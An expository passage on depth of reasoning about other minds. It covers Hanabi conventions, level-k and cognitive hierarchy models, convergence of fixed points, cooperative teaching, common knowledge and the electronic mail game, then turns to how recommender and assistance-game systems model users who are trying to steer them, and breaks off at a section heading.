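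How deeply people reason can also depend on what they expect of their partner. Mayn's doctoral dissertation reports that people may interpret the same ambiguous message literally or look for a hidden meaning, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is. Similarly, the students in Alaoui and Penta's study played at different depths depending on which opponent they expected.

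### Conventions in the card game Hanabi

Reference games with a few pictures leave out most of what people normally rely on to understand each other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) looked at a richer task, the card game Hanabi. Two players together build a stack of cards in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The players lose a life when one of them plays a card that doesn't fit, and the third such mistake ends the game.

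A hint often means more than its literal content. Telling a partner that a card is red doesn't reveal its number, but between experienced players it may mean "play this card now". Fukushima and Puphal measured this extra meaning by calculating, for every card played, the probability that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

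A gap of zero means that players succeeded exactly as often as expected from the literal information. A positive gap suggests that they shared a convention, but it could also come from a partner who tends to give hints about cards that are safe to play.

The study compared people with five levels of AI agent. Level-1 agents learn to treat past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint carries only its literal content. Agents at each higher level learn to interpret actions as if an agent one level below had chosen them. The human data came from 425 games on a public website. The table shows the convention gap in percentage points.

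| Card played | Level-1 agents | Level-5 agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cards | 1.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| The partner has just hinted its colour | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| The partner has just hinted its number | 3.7 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| The partner has just hinted the colour of a different card | Not reported | 13.7 | 61.3 |

After a colour hint, the level-5 agents played cards with a predicted failure rate of 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. People did equally well. The biggest difference was in the last row, which includes a move players call a finesse, where a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. In 193 such plays after colour hints, the predicted failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. The agents hardly ever made this move.

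If the levels measured how deeply people reason, people should have matched one level, or a mixture of levels, across different kinds of play. Fukushima and Puphal compared 20 kinds of play and found that the human gap fell within the agents' range in only four. Three of these were plays of the newest card straight after a colour hint. In those three, the agents' gap was already 47 to 55 points at level 2 and barely grew at higher levels. The human gap was 51 or 52 points, in line with the agents at levels 2 and 3. In the other 16 kinds of play, the human gap was larger than the agents' gap at every level.

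They also tried to estimate an average depth, τ, with a version of the Poisson distribution that Camerer and colleagues used for the cognitive hierarchy. The estimate reached 8, the highest value they allowed, in nearly every repetition, because no mixture of the five levels could reproduce the human results. Adding a fixed bonus of about 14 points to the 16 kinds of play improved the fit but did not identify a depth. A later fit to the other four kinds alone gave a τ of 4.3, but the researchers draw no conclusion from it because they had not planned this analysis.

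So the study doesn't show that people reason more deeply than a level-5 agent, or that they stop at level 2. The levels come from a training method and are not the levels of the cognitive hierarchy. The agents did all their reasoning about lower levels during training. The players on the website belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, and a player who knows what a finesse means can respond correctly without working out what the partner believes. The results therefore don't conflict with the low levels found in laboratory games, where people have to reason on the spot about an unfamiliar problem.

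General skill doesn't explain the human advantage either. Level-5 agents averaged about 24 points and people 18.5. In a second collection of 1,752 games from the same community, which excluded low scores, people's average score was close to the agents' and the gap was 27.6, slightly larger than in the first. But the players in both collections had learned a system, so the games provide little evidence about how a newcomer would play.

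### How people manage without deep nesting

A convention lets people benefit from reasoning that they or others did earlier. In the Hanabi data, pairs who had played only one recorded game together, and who appeared in at most two games each, still had a gap of 22 points. They seem to have arrived with the same conventions and had no need to work out each other's intentions from scratch.

A convention causes difficulty when only one partner knows it. When a level-5 agent played with a level-1 agent, it kept treating colour hints as instructions to play, and its failure rate on those plays rose from about 1% to 13%. The pair scored 19.3 on average, compared with 21.1 for two level-1 agents. Agents at levels 2 to 5 worked well with one another, probably because each level's conventions largely include those of the level below.

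People may also turn their own reasoning into habits. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, by White, Mu and Goodman, explores the idea that speakers learn from experience which words work, so they don't have to reason about the listener each time. Vogel and colleagues built a similar listener from a small neural network. During training, it and a speaker network took turns learning from each other, but afterwards it chose a face directly from the word and the visible features. It got 70% right on the "glasses" problem and, like people, did worse on it than on "moustache". A system can therefore behave as if it reasons two steps deep without doing any such reasoning when it responds.

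Learning from examples also has limits. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network on 1,700 games to imitate human Hanabi players. It learned the common response to colour hints, but its gap after a hint about a different card was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. More data might help, because these plays were rare in the training games and a network trained to imitate level-5 agents matched them more closely as the number of games grew.

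Shared context removes much of the remaining ambiguity. Duff and colleagues give the example of a bakery that sells apple pie, apple pie with a crumb topping, and Black Forest cake. A customer who asks for "apple pie" probably wants the plain one, and the baker can work this out by imagining a literal speaker, who would have more ways to describe the pie with the topping. If the only apple pie on sale that day has the topping, the baker can tell which pie the customer means without reasoning about the customer.

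*Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky, 2021) suggests how often a listener can succeed using only literal meaning and context. The study used descriptions that people had typed to help a partner pick one of three coloured squares. A literal listener that had learned which colours each word fits chose the right square 83.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One round of the Rational Speech Act model raised this to 87.3%. The literal listener did well partly because the speakers had seen all three colours and could choose their words accordingly.

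Hu and colleagues left out the listeners' messages to keep the comparison simple, but in the original game both players could write to each other at any time. In ordinary conversation, too, an unsure listener can ask, and a speaker who sees the wrong reaction can try again. Duff and colleagues describe work by Hawkins and colleagues on games in which the speaker can't see some of the objects. Listeners sometimes forget at first that the speaker can't mean those objects, then make more effort once they find they need to. Such feedback lets two people start with a shallow interpretation and correct it when it fails.

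## Whether endless nesting settles on a fixed point

People rarely reason about each other's beliefs beyond a few levels, but many theories assume that this reasoning continues forever and converges to a fixed point. This assumption raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a fixed point exists, whether reasoning one step at a time reaches it, and whether people do better there than if they had stopped early. The answers can differ even within one game.

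Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. No pair of numbers is a fixed point, because a player who didn't win would always rather have named a higher one, so a chain of best responses climbs forever. By contrast, John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one fixed point, called an equilibrium, as long as players may choose at random. But a player who reasons one step at a time may never find it.

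### Games that settle and games that cycle

In the guessing game, each step of reasoning multiplies the guess by two-thirds, so the guesses shrink toward 0 wherever they start. From 50, it takes ten steps to get below 1. When the target is four-thirds of the average, both 0 and 100 are fixed points, but step-by-step reasoning from any guess above 0 leads away from 0 and toward 100.

Endless nesting does not always settle on a fixed point. Levin and Zhang give the example of a game where two players each choose Hawk or Dove. Two Doves earn 30 each and two Hawks earn nothing. If one player chooses each, the Hawk earns 70 and the Dove 20. Against a level-0 player who chooses at random, Hawk earns 35 on average and Dove 25, so a level-1 player chooses Hawk. A level-2 player responds with Dove, a level-3 player with Hawk, and the choice keeps alternating at every higher level. The game has three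 equilibria. Either player can be the Hawk while the other is the Dove, or both can choose Dove with probability one third. A level-1 player and a level-2 player reach an equilibrium by luck, but two level-1 players both choose Hawk and earn nothing.

Matching pennies is a purer case of conflict. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides are the same and loses 1 if they differ. If the mismatcher is going to show heads, the matcher should show heads too. The mismatcher should then switch to tails, the matcher should follow, and the mismatcher should go back to heads, so the reasoning repeats every four steps. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds, and exact best responses never reach it from any other starting point.

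Noisy responses can change this. Suppose players choose better options more often, without always choosing the best. Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads and q the probability that the mismatcher does. Heads then earns the matcher 2q − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2q. In the usual formula for noisy choice, the logit, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its payoff:

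p = e^(β(2q − 1)) / [e^(β(2q − 1)) + e^(β(1 − 2q))]

The precision parameter, β, sets how reliably players choose the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach exact best responses. It is easier to work with each player's lean toward heads, x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, which runs from −1 (always tails) through 0 (even odds) to 1 (always heads). The responses then become

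x = tanh(βy) and y = −tanh(βx)

where tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)). Except at 0, tanh(z) is always closer to 0 than z is, so each new lean is smaller than β times the last one. When β is below 1, the leans must shrink to 0, and the players settle at even odds. Near 0, however, tanh(z) is almost equal to z. When β is above 1, a small lean therefore grows with each step, until it reaches the size m at which m = tanh(βm). From then on the players go round in a cycle.

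The table follows one chain of responses, starting from a mismatcher who always shows heads. The figures are the probability of heads.

| Step | Player | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mismatcher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Matcher | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | Mismatcher | 39% | 2% |
| 3 | Matcher | 44% | 2% |
| 4 | Mismatcher | 53% | 98% |
| 5 | Matcher | 51% | 98% |

Economists call a fixed point of noisy responses a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players make mistakes, but each has correct beliefs about how often the other chooses each option. Matching pennies has only one such equilibrium, even odds, at every value of β. The first equation above implies that x and y have the same sign, and the second implies that they have opposite signs, so both must be 0. However, step-by-step reasoning converges to this equilibrium only when the players are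 noisy enough. Doubling the stakes would halve the threshold of 1.

A player who picks heads or tails with equal probability earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. This is safe, but a player who knows that the opponent favors heads can earn more.

### What very deep players in the cognitive hierarchy do

In the level-k model, a player's beliefs about the others don't get closer to the truth as the player's level rises. A level-50 player would expect every other player to be at level 49. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) contrasts this with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players' beliefs converge as their level rises.

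Players in the cognitive hierarchy overlook only the people at their own level or above, so players at higher levels have a more accurate picture of the population. If the average level is 1.5, a level-4 player overlooks 6.6% of the population and a level-6 player only 0.4%. A player at a very high level therefore comes close to a best response to the actual population. In a game with finitely many options and no ties, the choice stops changing beyond some level.

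This end point is usually not an equilibrium. In the guessing game, the end point is about 22, while the equilibrium is 0. If everyone learned to reason as the deepest players do, the average would fall and 22 would no longer be a good guess.

### Teaching by example

Players in these games gain at each other's expense. When two people want the same thing, endless reasoning has a better chance of settling. Take a teacher who chooses an example to convey an idea, and a learner who asks which idea would have made the teacher choose it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, describe the fixed point of this process with two equations. If P_T(d | h) is the probability that the teacher shows example d to convey idea h, and P_L(h | d) is the probability that the learner infers h from d, then

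P_L(h | d) ∝ P_T(d | h) · P_L0(h)

P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d) · P_T0(d)

P_L0(h) is how likely the learner thinks each idea is before seeing an example, and P_T0(d) is how likely the teacher is to use each example regardless of the idea being taught. If all ideas start out equally likely, and so do all examples, repeated division is enough to solve the equations. Suppose a teacher wants to convey either "squares only" or "any shape", and can show a square or a circle. A 1 means the example fits the idea.

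| | "Squares only" | "Any shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the learner's interpretation, and dividing each column of the result by its total gives the teacher's choices. Repeating these two steps is called Sinkhorn scaling.

At first, a learner who sees a square gives "squares only" and "any shape" a probability of one-half each. A teacher who means "any shape" then shows the circle two times out of three, because the circle rules out "squares only". Knowing this, the learner who sees a square gives "squares only" a probability of three-quarters. Yang and colleagues show that after k rounds this learner still gives "any shape" a probability of 1/(2k). Their formulas imply that the learner gets the right idea with an average probability of 1 − 1/(2k + 1). This is 67% after one round, 80% after two and 95% after ten, and it approaches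 100% without ever reaching it.

Whether communication works well at the fixed point depends on how many ways there are to pair each idea with a different example that fits it. Yang and colleagues prove that a table with equal numbers of rows and columns settles if there is at least one such pairing, and that communication at the fixed point is perfect only if there is exactly one. In this example, the only possible pairing is the square with "squares only" and the circle with "any shape". If both shapes fitted both ideas equally well, there would be two pairings. The table would then settle at once with every probability at one-half, and more reasoning would not help.

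Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that every table with no empty row or column converges. The number of examples usually differs from the number of ideas, and in that case the teacher's and learner's final tables differ, but each can still be derived from the other.

Their results also explain why the shapes example takes so long. If every non-zero entry belongs to some complete pairing, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each round. The entry for the square under "any shape" belongs to none, so it shrinks toward zero slowly. Setting it to zero at the start would lead to the same end point immediately.

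The learner's probabilities can converge quickly even when communication is poor. Suppose the entries are 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, so that both examples fit both ideas to some degree. After two rounds, the learner's probabilities are within 0.003 of their final values. But even at the fixed point, the learner gets the right idea only 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

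### Whether it pays to reason to the end

Wang, Wang and colleagues show in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) that many models of teaching, language and robotics differ mainly in how many rounds of this scaling they use. Some continue until the table settles, while others stop after one or two steps. To compare the two approaches, they simulated pairs whose tables differed slightly, altering 3% of the entries in one party's copy. As the alterations grew, pairs who stopped after one step lost more accuracy than pairs who continued until the tables settled. Continuing also had the advantage more often as the tables grew from 25 rows and columns to 400.

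The teacher and learner in these simulations disagreed about which examples fitted which ideas, but both always reasoned to the same depth. The results therefore don't show what happens when a learner reasons all the way to the fixed point about a teacher who stopped after one step.

The simulations also show that this robustness has a limit, which depends on how strongly each party favours the option that works best. When a parameter sets this preference to a moderate level, a small disagreement between the two tables makes the plans differ only slightly. At very high values, each party commits to a single pairing of examples with ideas, and a disagreement that leads one of them to choose a different pairing can leave their plans completely mismatched.

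People's interpretations matched the result of endless reasoning well in one case. When told that two of three apples are red, they usually take this to mean exactly two, although the statement is also literally true when all three are red. Endless reasoning leads to that reading with certainty, while one step gets the right number only half the time on average. But people may have learned that "two" means "exactly two", in which case they don't need to reason about the speaker.

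A learner can also make up for shallow reasoning by seeing more examples. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, compare two teacher-learner pairs. The cooperative pair redoes the scaling before every example. In the other pair, the teacher picks examples at random and the learner interprets them accordingly. Both learners become certain of the right idea, provided the ideas predict different examples, but the cooperative learner gets there with considerably fewer.

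### Speakers, listeners and the rationality parameter

The Rational Speech Act model is the same procedure when the rationality parameter, α, is 1, no word carries a penalty and all the objects are equally likely. The problem with the three faces has exactly one complete pairing of words with faces. With endless reasoning, a listener who hears "glasses" would therefore always choose the right face, but only 52% of people did.

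When α is not 1, the speaker raises the listener's probabilities to the power α in every round before choosing a word. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of two paint samples, using the word "red" or "orange", and each word fits one sample twice as well as the other. A literal listener gives the better-fitting sample odds of 2 to 1. Each round raises the odds to the power α, so after t rounds they are

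odds = 2^(α^t)

The table shows the probability that the listener gives to the better-fitting sample.

| Rounds | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 85% |
| 10 | 56% | 67% | 99% |

Each round reduces the difference between the words' meanings when α is below 1, until the words mean nothing, and increases it when α is above 1, until each word refers to exactly one sample.

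Many researchers had assumed that further reasoning always makes communication more successful. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy proved in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* that it increases something else, the sum

G = H + α · E

E is the expected utility, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the right object, minus the cost of the words. H is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which measures how unpredictable her word is to someone who knows which object she means. It is 0 if she always uses the same word for the same object, and highest if she picks words at random.

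The proof treats each round as two moves. First the speaker chooses the rule that maximizes G given the listener's current interpretation, and then the listener chooses the interpretation that maximizes G given that rule. Neither move can lower G, and G has an upper limit, so its value must converge.

The listener's move can raise G only by raising expected utility, because he has no influence on H. The speaker can raise G by becoming less predictable, even if the listener then understands her less often. In the paint example with α at 0.9, expected utility falls from −0.65 after the first round toward −0.69, the value for pure guessing, while G rises throughout.

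Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that G is highest when the speaker chooses words at random if α is below 1, and when each object has its own word if α is above 1. They assume equally likely objects, as many words as objects, no costs, and words that never rule an object out. If some words do rule objects out, as "hat" does in the problem with the faces, the speaker can't become completely random, but with α below 1 the process still settles at a point with lower expected utility than it reaches when α is 1 or more.

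G converges, but the speaker and listener may not reach the best fixed point. In the paint example with α at 1.2, a listener who starts with even odds stays there. If "red" had fitted the more orange sample better, further reasoning would have made that reversed meaning exact. The literal meanings of the words therefore determine which convention emerges.

The end point also depends on why the speaker's choices are noisy. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret unpredictability as saved effort, since choosing words carefully takes work. But this interpretation also rewards the speaker for varying her words when it does no good. They added a word, "friend", that fits all three faces. With α at 0.5, the standard model's speaker ends up using all the words about equally often. In their alternative model, where the speaker also favours the words she uses most, she ends up saying "friend" every time.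 Neither speaker tells the listener much, but the second is more believable. The two models fit people's choices about equally well after a few rounds, so the human data don't show which end point is right.

The parameter α, like β in matching pennies, sets how precisely someone responds. High precision helps a speaker and listener settle on a perfect code, because each round makes both easier to understand. But it stops the players in matching pennies from settling, because each wants to undo what the other has just done.

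### Common knowledge as a fixed point

Some facts are so public that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on forever. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. If E¹A means everyone knows A, and EᵐA means everyone knows Eᵐ⁻¹A, then A is common knowledge when EᵐA is true for every m. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, but who may each think they are the only one who knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

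Another definition avoids the infinite list. If C means that A is common knowledge, then

C = everyone knows both A and C

This makes common knowledge a fixed point, because adding "everyone knows it" leaves it unchanged. The logician Jon Barwise argued that this is the better analysis. In *Three views of common knowledge*, he compared it with the infinite list and with a third view, based on the situation people share, and found that no two are equivalent.

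The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1969 how people can have common knowledge without thinking infinitely many thoughts. A few conditions produce the whole list. There must be a public event that everyone notices, and anyone who notices it must be able to tell that everyone else has noticed it too and to infer A from it. If people also know that they draw the same conclusions from the event, every further layer follows. Lewis took the layers to be things people have reason to believe, whether or not they ever think of them. The students therefore don't need to work through the layers one at a time. Similarly, someone who has watched a cake being moved in plain view of four people can answer a long question about those people's beliefs in one step.

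How much of the list people need depends on the problem. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) compare two puzzles. In one, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. If two children are muddy, each sees the other's mud, so neither can answer the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered at once, so both say yes the second time. If k children are muddy, they say yes the kth time.

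Two muddy children learn something from their father's announcement even though both could already see mud. Before he spoke, neither could be sure that the other saw any. In general, k muddy children start with k − 1 layers of "everyone knows" and need k. The announcement gives them all the layers at once, but one more would have been enough.

The other puzzle has no such limit. Two generals will win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and any messenger may be captured. If one general proposes an attack at dawn, he can't rely on the plan until he hears that his message arrived. The other can't rely on it until he hears that his reply arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that generals who follow a correct plan attack only when it is common knowledge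 that they are attacking. Messages that may go missing can never produce common knowledge, so the generals never attack.

The main difficulty is that common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same moment. The infinite number of layers is not the only obstacle. Fischer and Immerman showed that if each person can be in only a limited number of states of mind, some finite number of layers is equivalent to common knowledge, but the generals can't reach that number either. Fagin and colleagues describe a channel that always delivers a message within a second, though the message doesn't say when it was sent. After one second the sender knows that the receiver knows of it, but each repetition of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message gives the time of sending, its contents become common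 knowledge one second after that time, without the two having to add layers one by one.

### Describing an infinite hierarchy with types

Most beliefs about other people are less certain than this. An investor may think that prices will probably rise, that other investors probably agree, and that they have some idea of what she thinks. A complete description of such beliefs would require an infinite list of probabilities about probabilities.

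The economist John Harsanyi avoided this with the idea of a type. Suppose every investor is either calm or nervous. A calm investor thinks a price rise is 70% likely and is 90% sure that the other investor is calm. A nervous investor thinks a rise is 40% likely and is 50% sure that the other is calm. These four numbers determine beliefs of every order. A calm investor is 90% sure that the other thinks a rise is 70% likely, and the next layer follows in the same way.

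Types can describe every possible hierarchy, with no need for further layers on top of the infinite list. Mertens and Zamir (1985) proved this in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* by showing that a complete hierarchy already includes beliefs about the other players' complete hierarchies. This is a fixed point too, because adding another layer to the set of all types gives back the same set.

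Their proof relied on assumptions about what it means for two beliefs to be close. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1996) proved that a space of all possible types exists without those assumptions. But they had also found that some consistent lists of beliefs don't describe any type when the assumptions are dropped. In such cases, a person's beliefs at every finite order don't fully describe what that person believes.

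Mertens and Zamir also showed that a game with a finite number of states can approximate any game of this kind. But players with nearly the same beliefs do not always behave in nearly the same way, so this result does not justify ignoring very deep layers of belief.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that they may not. His paper *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) turned the two generals problem into a game with definite probabilities. In Strzalecki's version, the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the first general finds out which. If the enemy is weak, the first general's computer automatically emails the second general's, which automatically confirms, and the first computer confirms the confirmation. This continues until a message is lost, which happens to each message with a small probability ε. Each general sees only how many messages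 his own computer has sent.

A general who doesn't attack earns 0. If both attack a weak enemy, each earns 1. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. If it were common knowledge that the enemy is weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium. (So would staying at home.)

Suppose messages go missing 10% of the time. The argument then moves up one message at a time:

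- If the first general's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so he stays at home.
- If the second general's computer has sent nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first message went missing. The probability that the enemy is strong is 91%, so he stays at home too.
- If the first general's computer has sent one message and received no answer, the probability that his own message went missing is 53%, slightly more than the probability that the answer did. In that case the second general stays at home. Even if he attacks in the other case, attacking earns the first general at most 0.53 × (−2) + 0.47 × 1, or about −0.6.
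- If the second general's computer has sent one message, he faces the same odds. There is a 53% chance that this message went missing and that the first general is in the position just described.

The last two steps repeat for any number of messages. After a hundred confirmations, both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows it, and so on through a large but finite number of layers, yet the argument still rules out every strategy except never attacking. They therefore earn 0, whereas common knowledge would give them a chance to earn 1.

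Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like this, and Strzalecki shows that players with a limited depth of reasoning need not do so. He assumes that level-0 generals always attack. In the level-k model, a first general at level k attacks once his computer has sent more than k/2 messages. Players at every level attack after enough messages, but the number needed rises with the level, so no single number is enough for all levels.

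In the cognitive hierarchy, the same number of messages can be enough for players at every level to attack. A deep player thinks his opponent may be a shallow one, who attacks readily. This makes attacking worthwhile for him, which makes it safer for players above him. With an average level of 1.5 and a 10% chance of losing each message, players at every level attack once the first general's computer has sent two messages and the second general's has sent one. Strzalecki proves that the same holds for a wide range of beliefs, as long as players don't put too much weight on opponents just below their own level. The result also holds if fewer than a third of players reason without limit, provided they know how rare they are.

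The generals' success therefore depends on how deeply each believes the other reasons. A player who could reason forever would still attack if he expected most other players to reason only a few steps. Stopping early is better here because shallow reasoners can win a battle that perfect reasoners would never fight.

The early rounds of an experiment that Strzalecki describes fit this account. People played a version of the game with a limit on the number of messages. At first, very few refused to attack, and everyone attacked after six or more messages. As they played again with new partners, they required more messages before attacking, and eventually more than the limit allowed. Repetition moved them toward the result of endless reasoning, much as guesses in the guessing game fell toward 0 over four rounds. They may have been thinking more deeply, or just learned to expect more caution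 from others.

Other theorists have responded by using stricter measures of how close two beliefs are. Under these measures, a player who has received many confirmations is still far from common knowledge, so we should no longer be surprised that he acts differently than he would with it. This removes the paradox but doesn't help anyone decide how many layers to keep, because whether two hierarchies are close in this sense depends on their deepest layers.

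### When stopping early is a good approximation

Stopping early is safe when each round changes the answer by at most a fixed fraction, r, of the previous change. If the last change was c, all the remaining changes together can't exceed

c · r / (1 − r)

In the guessing game, r is 2/3, so the remaining distance to the fixed point is twice the last change. In matching pennies with β at 0.5, the remaining distance is no larger than the last change. In the best case, the answer stops changing altogether. With three muddy children, three layers give the same answer as infinitely many, and in some assistance games a single round reaches the fixed point.

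A common way to check an approximation is to run one more round and see whether the answer changes. This can mislead when convergence is slow. In the example with the square and the circle, the learner's remaining doubt falls from 5% to 4.5% between the tenth and eleventh rounds. That change is small, but the doubt still has about ten times as far to fall before it reaches zero.

In the electronic mail game, checking whether the answer changes from one level to the next can fail. Under the level-k model, a first general whose computer has sent ten messages attacks at every level from 0 to 19. Someone testing one level after another would see no change and might well conclude that the answer had settled, but from level 20 on, the general stays at home. Cycles are easier to spot, but the answer then depends on where the reasoning stops, so no depth is a good approximation.

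All of these tests assume that the fixed point is the right target. If people stop early, a model that also stops early may describe them better than the fixed point does. In Nagel's experiment, a guess of 22 was far from the guessing game's equilibrium but close to the best possible guess.

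## How learning systems model a person who is modelling them

A film recommender suggests a film set in space to someone who loves science fiction. She finds the film dull but clicks "like", because she expects a "dislike" to stop the system from suggesting films about space. A system that takes the click as an honest report will learn that she likes dull films. To interpret the click correctly, the system needs a model of her that includes her model of the system.

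### Four kinds of user model

Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, divide user models into four kinds, according to how far they assume that people adapt to the system:

- **Fixed behaviour.** The designer decides in advance how users behave, and nothing a user does changes the model. It may be a detailed simulation of human thinking, but it can't allow for many differences between individuals.
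- **A passive user with a profile.** The system learns a user's tastes from her reactions, and assumes that each reaction depends only on the item in front of her. Many successful recommenders work like this.
- **A user who plans around an unchanging system.** The system assumes that she is pursuing a goal and works out the goal from her actions, but not that she expects it to learn from them.
- **A user who plans around a system that adapts to her.** She expects her answers to change what the system does next, so the system's model of her has to contain a model of the system.

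Only a model of the last kind can explain the film viewer's click. In 2019, most user models had fixed behaviour or a passive profile. Çelikok and colleagues call the four kinds "levels", but they are not levels of reasoning about beliefs. For example, a designer could write a fixed model of a level-3 player.

### A system that expects its user to steer it

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, built a system that models the person as trying to steer it. They tested it on a version of Twenty Questions in which the person has a target word and the system keeps asking whether other words are relevant to it.

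They start with a simple learner that takes every answer as an honest but noisy report. It describes each option k by a list of features, x_k, and assumes that the user gives each feature a certain weight. If θ is the list of weights, the relevance of option k is x_k · θ, and

P(yes to option k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_k · θ))

After each answer, the learner updates its estimate of θ. It then picks the next option at random, giving each option a probability equal to its current chance of being the best.

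Next, they add a user who knows what she wants and how the simple learner will react. In one example, ten options lie along a line with two peaks of relevance, one higher than the other. The system first asks about an option between the peaks, to which an honest user would say "yes" only 6% of the time. But the user does best to say "yes", because this makes the system more likely to try something near the higher peak next.

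Finally, they build a learner that interprets answers as coming from such a user. If h is the history of questions and answers so far, including the current question, the probability that she gives answer y is

P(y | h, θ) = e^(β · Q(h, y, θ)) / [e^(β · Q(h, yes, θ)) + e^(β · Q(h, no, θ))]

Q is the value of an answer to the user, and β sets how reliably she gives the better one. For a user who looks one question ahead,

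Q(h, y, θ) = Σ_k P(next option is k | h, y) · (x_k · θ)

The model uses the simple learner's probabilities for the next option, so its user thinks the system takes her answers literally. The relevance of the current option doesn't affect her choice between "yes" and "no", because the system has already asked about it and she can only influence what comes next.

An example with two options shows how much more this learner can get from one answer. Suppose one option has a relevance of 0.5 and the other −0.5, and the system doesn't know which is which. It asks about option 1, and the user says "yes".

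- An honest user says "yes" to the better option 62% of the time and to the worse one 38% of the time. The simple learner therefore raises the probability that option 1 is better from 50% to 62%.
- A planning user considers what the simple learner will do next. Suppose it would pick option 1 again with a probability of 60% after a "yes" and 40% after a "no". If option 1 is better, "yes" is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 to her and "no" is worth −0.1. With β at 20, the value in most of the simulations, she says "yes" 98% of the time. If option 1 is worse, she says it only 2% of the time. The learner that expects planning therefore raises the probability to 98%.

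As β grows, this probability approaches 100%. Peltola and colleagues point out that a single answer then shows which option is better, even if the options have nothing in common and an honest answer about one would therefore reveal nothing about the other.

In their simulations, planned answers helped even the simple learner, and the learner that expected them did better still. It did much worse when the simulated user was in fact honest. For the experiment with people, they therefore used a learner that allows for both possibilities:

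P(y) = (1 − a) · P(y if she is honest) + a · P(y if she is planning)

The learner starts with no view about the weight a, and estimates it from the answers along with θ.

Ten university students and researchers played with both this system and the simple one, using the same 20 target words. Each round had 15 questions, and the participants didn't know which system they were using. The system that allowed for planning picked more relevant words on average, and the difference in cumulative relevance was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

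The researchers had told participants to help the system find the word as fast as possible, and offered an extra cinema ticket for speed. People who are just looking for a film may put less thought into steering the system. The better system also allowed for honest answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people planned most of their answers, or that a system that always expects planning would have done as well.

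In the terminology of assistance games, the simple system is a literal learner, the user who plans is a pedagogic person, and the system that expects her to plan is a pragmatic learner. The nesting stops there because the user doesn't suspect that the system expects her to plan, although she could exploit this expectation if she did.

In a supplement to their paper, Peltola and colleagues explain that deeper models quickly become impractical to compute, and that their simpler one needs less computing and less data. They don't cite any evidence about how many layers of belief people can handle. They say they wouldn't expect users to predict a system's behaviour far ahead, but this is about how many questions ahead a user plans, which is separate from how many layers of belief she reasons through. She could plan ten questions ahead while thinking that the system takes her answers completely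 literally.

### Assistance games and the endless regress

Twenty Questions is close to an assistance game, because only the person knows the goal that she and the system share. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use an older name for these games, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. An assistance game consists of

- a set of states of the world, s, and the probability of moving from one to another after each pair of actions
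- the actions available to the person, a_H, and to the machine, a_R
- a set of possible goals, θ, and the probability the machine gives each one at the start
- a reward, r(s, a_H, a_R, θ), which is the same for both players
- a discount factor, γ, that makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximize the total reward, so the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal the goal to the machine. She never gains by misleading it about the goal, but a user whose interests differ from a company's might gain by misleading the company's system.

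The machine needs a belief about the goal, the person needs a belief about the machine's belief, the machine needs a belief about that belief, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced these games in 2016, showed that one can find the best pair of strategies without working through this regress. But their method assumes that both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies beforehand. Without those assumptions, a designer has to end the regress some other way.

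### Cutting the regress at a set depth

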